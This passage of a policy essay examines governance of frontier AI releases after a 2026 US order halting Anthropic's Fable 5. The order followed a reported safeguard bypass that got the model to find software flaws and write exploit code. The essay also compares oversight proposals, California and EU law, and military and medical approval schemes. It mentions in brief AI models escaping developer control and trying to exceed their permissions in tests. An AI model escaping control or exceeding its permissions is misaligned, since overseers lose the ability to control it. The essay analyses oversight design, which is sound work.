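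The order seems to have been based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. It objected that no developer could release anything if this were enough reason to withdraw a model, and said that other public models could find the same flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), later tests showed that several weaker models found the flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration code.

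It is harder to establish who assessed the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also tested Fable before release and approved it. If both accounts are right, the government's assessors thought well of the safeguards that the order implied were inadequate. Lutnick may have overruled them or not asked them, or they may have changed their minds twice.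 A published finding from CAISI would have shown which of these happened.

An official who hears that a powerful model's safeguards have failed may be right to stop it first and investigate afterwards. But the longer the halt lasts, the stronger the evidence needs to be. Suppose each day offline does 1 unit of harm and a serious flaw in the safeguards, left unfixed, would do 100. A two-day halt for tests is worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is serious is above 2%, but a 19-day halt is worthwhile only if that chance is above 19%. CAISI could have tested Anthropic's main claim in a few days by giving Amazon's prompts to the other models.

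Little of the administration's side is public. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. A narrow bypass can also be an early sign of worse ones, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a method that defeats most of a model's safeguards at once. These are good reasons for tests and closer monitoring, but they apply to every company's models, not only Fable.

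On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests than before. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Atlantic Council adds that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. The two sides negotiated this in private, so another company could not tell what it would have to do to avoid a similar order.

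### OpenAI's limited release

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. It showed the government its plans and the models' abilities, and officials asked it to begin with a limited release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that the company would start with a few trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were around 20 partners and that the government had approved them, which goes further than OpenAI's statement. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become normal, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch.

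OpenAI published much of the evidence. The strongest version, Sol, had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the company's Critical threshold. The government gave no public reasons for requesting a limited release or for ending it twelve days later.

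OpenAI formally made the decision, but its executives had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's product, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licence. The government gets much of the real authority over a release, but because that authority is informal, nobody has to sign, give reasons or answer an appeal. The article also warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and exclude the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret rules would make it difficult for outsiders to know.

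Releasing the model to 20 companies first was reasonable, given that its abilities had jumped. An agency could have asked for the same limited release under a public rule, and OpenAI could then have planned for it.

### Who could say no

Several proposals would replace these improvised decisions with something permanent. They differ most in who would have the last word.

| Proposal | Who could refuse | What they could stop |
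|---|---|---|
| Meta's preference | Each developer | Its own models |
| Industry standards body, backed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Each developer, under shared standards | Its own models |
| OpenAI's plan for federal law | Each developer, after government testing | Its own models |
| Binding independent board | Members from outside the company | A release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A release or continued use |
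| Amodei's November outline | The government | Risky training |
| Legislative approval | Elected representatives | Major AI systems that the government wants to use |

The argument for letting each company decide is that the developer knows its model best and can act within hours. But the developer also has the largest stake in going ahead, and if it releases a dangerous model, it imposes the risk on everyone else.

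A standards body would let companies share what they learn and make it harder for one of them to invent an easier test. The American nuclear industry set up a similar body after Three Mile Island. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects and grades plants, and the grades affect what operators pay for insurance. Operators had good reason to take it seriously, since a second bad accident anywhere could have closed them all. But most of them were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so nobody gained when another plant stood idle. AI companies gain when a competitor has to wait, so it is harder to trust them to judge each other. The nuclear institute also works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down.

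OpenAI's plan would make CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI could not block a release under this plan. Its findings would inform the public and the company, but a chief executive who disagreed with them could release the model anyway.

An independent board's decisions would be binding if the company could not release a model without its consent. American medical research already works this way. A hospital's managers may not approve a study that its ethics board has rejected, though they may reject one that the board has approved. An AI company's board would need members the company cannot dismiss and a budget it cannot cut. It would also have less experience to draw on, since medical ethics boards learn what a normal study looks like by reviewing many ordinary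 ones each year, while a board for frontier models might see only a handful of releases, each different from the last.

Anthropic and its chief executive have made three proposals that differ in how easily the government could stop a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, Anthropic asks for government power to block or deter the deployment of models that carry a significant risk of catastrophe. The company later sent members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes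 its developer's control.

A judge has no stake in the release and has to give reasons. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick would probably have lost, because weaker models could do what Fable had done. But the bill also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a release, as NASA's managers did to Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch. If nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, the government cannot easily show that one is foreseeable and near. Anthropic has an obvious interest in setting a high standard of proof, since it had just been subject to an order that didn't have to meet any standard.

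Dario Amodei's outline, published in November as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, deals with this better. Developers would have to assess the risks and submit to outside testing before anyone alleged a particular danger. Evaluators would already be working inside the companies, so they could start sooner. The government could block risky training as well as release, which matters because OpenAI's escaped research models showed that harm can come before release. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. That would give outsiders time to report before the decision, whereas METR's review of Anthropic's risk report came afterwards.

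David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the outline "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would write rules that keep smaller ones out. To address this, Anthropic's June framework leaves smaller companies out. It applies only to a developer of very large models whose annual AI revenue is above $500 million or whose annual AI research budget is above $1 billion. The size limit does not prevent evaluators from being captured. Those who spend years inside a company may come to share its view of what is normal, and some will hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators between companies would help. Paying them from a common fund would also help, by avoiding Boeing's arrangement, in which the company employed the people who checked its aircraft for the regulator.

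The Atlantic Council would have CAISI assess a model and let Kessler's bureau restrict it only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The Council warns that companies will stop sharing what they know if anything they volunteer can be used to shut them down, so the thresholds for a review should not depend on voluntary disclosure. These rules would have required a written case for the order of 12 June, though they would not have prevented it.

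The companies have meanwhile accepted much milder oversight. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules, but the company still decides whether to approve its model.

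### What California and the EU require

Neither California nor the European Union requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use one extensively internally. They must also publish a report by the time they release a model, and regularly send state officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

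SB 53 lets each company choose its approver, as long as it describes its internal governance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the minimum revenue at which the main duties apply, so the law works mostly by exposing companies that break their own promises. Other states are adding their own checks. Tam's legal guide, *United States*, lists New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028.

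The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, specifies in more detail who is responsible. Developers can sign it voluntarily as a way to meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must give named parts of its leadership responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, monitoring how well the company manages them, and independently checking all of this. The executive who monitors the risks should not also run the research or product work that creates them. The company must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead if a model exceeds that level. It normally sends the EU's AI Office a full report by the time it releases the model, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

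The European Commission can step in afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A public law therefore gives the Commission roughly the power that the Commerce Department improvised. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to gather evidence, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what that means. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, but the duties in the AI Act still bind it.

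The EU and California both use computing power to decide which models to cover, and the EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. A developer can work out how much computing power it will use before training begins, which makes the rule easy to apply. But Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* explains that further training with little computing power can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold. The NSA's secret tests measure ability directly, but no developer can tell in advance how its model will score. A good rule would use computing power to decide which models must be tested, and published criteria to decide what happens after the tests.

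### When the government deploys the AI itself

An army that builds an autonomous weapon develops, approves and uses it. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields them.

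Three officials must agree at each of two reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Before development, they check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and that there are plans to test it. Before fielding, they check that tests show the weapon working as intended in realistic conditions, and that operators can understand and control it. Holding two reviews is sensible because a weapon is much easier to refuse before anyone has built it. A weapon must be reviewed again if a later change to its software, mission or targets makes it substantially different.

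The three offices consider different aspects of the problem, but all of them belong to the organisation that wants the weapon. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision, and those that attack only targets an operator has selected. TheSECOND exemption depends heavily on what "selected" means. If software proposes a target and an operator has two seconds to agree, the target formally counts as selected, and no senior official has to check whether the operator had a real choice. The Pentagon doesn't normally publish the outcome of a review, so outsiders can't count how often the officials refuse.

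Some people would have elected representatives approve major government AI systems as well. California already requires a city's elected body to approve the rules for police use of military equipment. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–3 to let the police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme emergencies. A week later, after protests, they reversed the decision.

Those robots had human drivers, and the supervisors did not need to know how the machines worked to decide whether the police should be able to kill with them. A legislature is best placed to answer that kind of question. It is much less suited to deciding whether version 4 of a targeting program is reliable enough, and it would be slow to reconsider after each update. It could approve the purpose and set limits, such as a maximum error rate in independent tests, and leave an agency to apply them. Secret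 systems are harder to approve this way because a public debate may reveal too much, but a committee with security clearances could do the same job less openly.

### Moving authority down as evidence builds up

The level of approval required can change over time. In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne medicines without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

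Having a physician check the AI's first few hundred patients makes sense for catching common mistakes. If the AI chose badly for 5% of patients, a physician who checked the first 100 would be more than 99% likely to see at least one bad choice. At an error rate of 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 patients and over 99% after 500. Most errors would also do little lasting harm. A patient given the wrong cream for a rash can stop using it, and the physician's correction improves the next decision.

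The state would learn little from the same checks about a rare mistake, such as treating a serious disease as acne. If that happened to one patient in 5,000, there would be a 90% chance that it happened to none of the first 500. Suppose the AI then saw 200 patients a week and a physician checked 20 of them. The mistake would happen about every six months, but it would be among the cases the physician checked only about once every five years. Utah limits this problem mainly by restricting what the AI may do, and a patient who does not get better can still see a doctor.

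To apply the same method to catastrophic risks from AI models, a company would have to release the models and wait. If each major release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company made ten a year, it would have a 61% chance of going 50 years without one. It could therefore have a clean record for decades while taking a risk that few people would accept. The first clear evidence against a model might be the catastrophe itself, which could not be corrected afterward the way a physician can correct an error in Utah's system. Each release is also a different model, so a good record for one is only limited evidence about the next. Utah's system would have a similar problem if Nolla Health replaced its AI after the 500th patient and did not restart the count.

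AI companies can still use staged supervision for faults that are frequent and reversible, such as flattery or mistakes in routine code. For catastrophic risks, they need to track failures that happen often enough to count but don't cause a disaster. Examples include a model trying to exceed its permissions in a sealed test environment, or assessors failing to spot a deliberately misaligned model. These events are useful only if companies respond to them with tighter supervision. NASA had years of damaged seals to learn from but came to treat them as normal. The rule should state how many such events return a decision to the senior approver, and each new model should start with the strictest checks.
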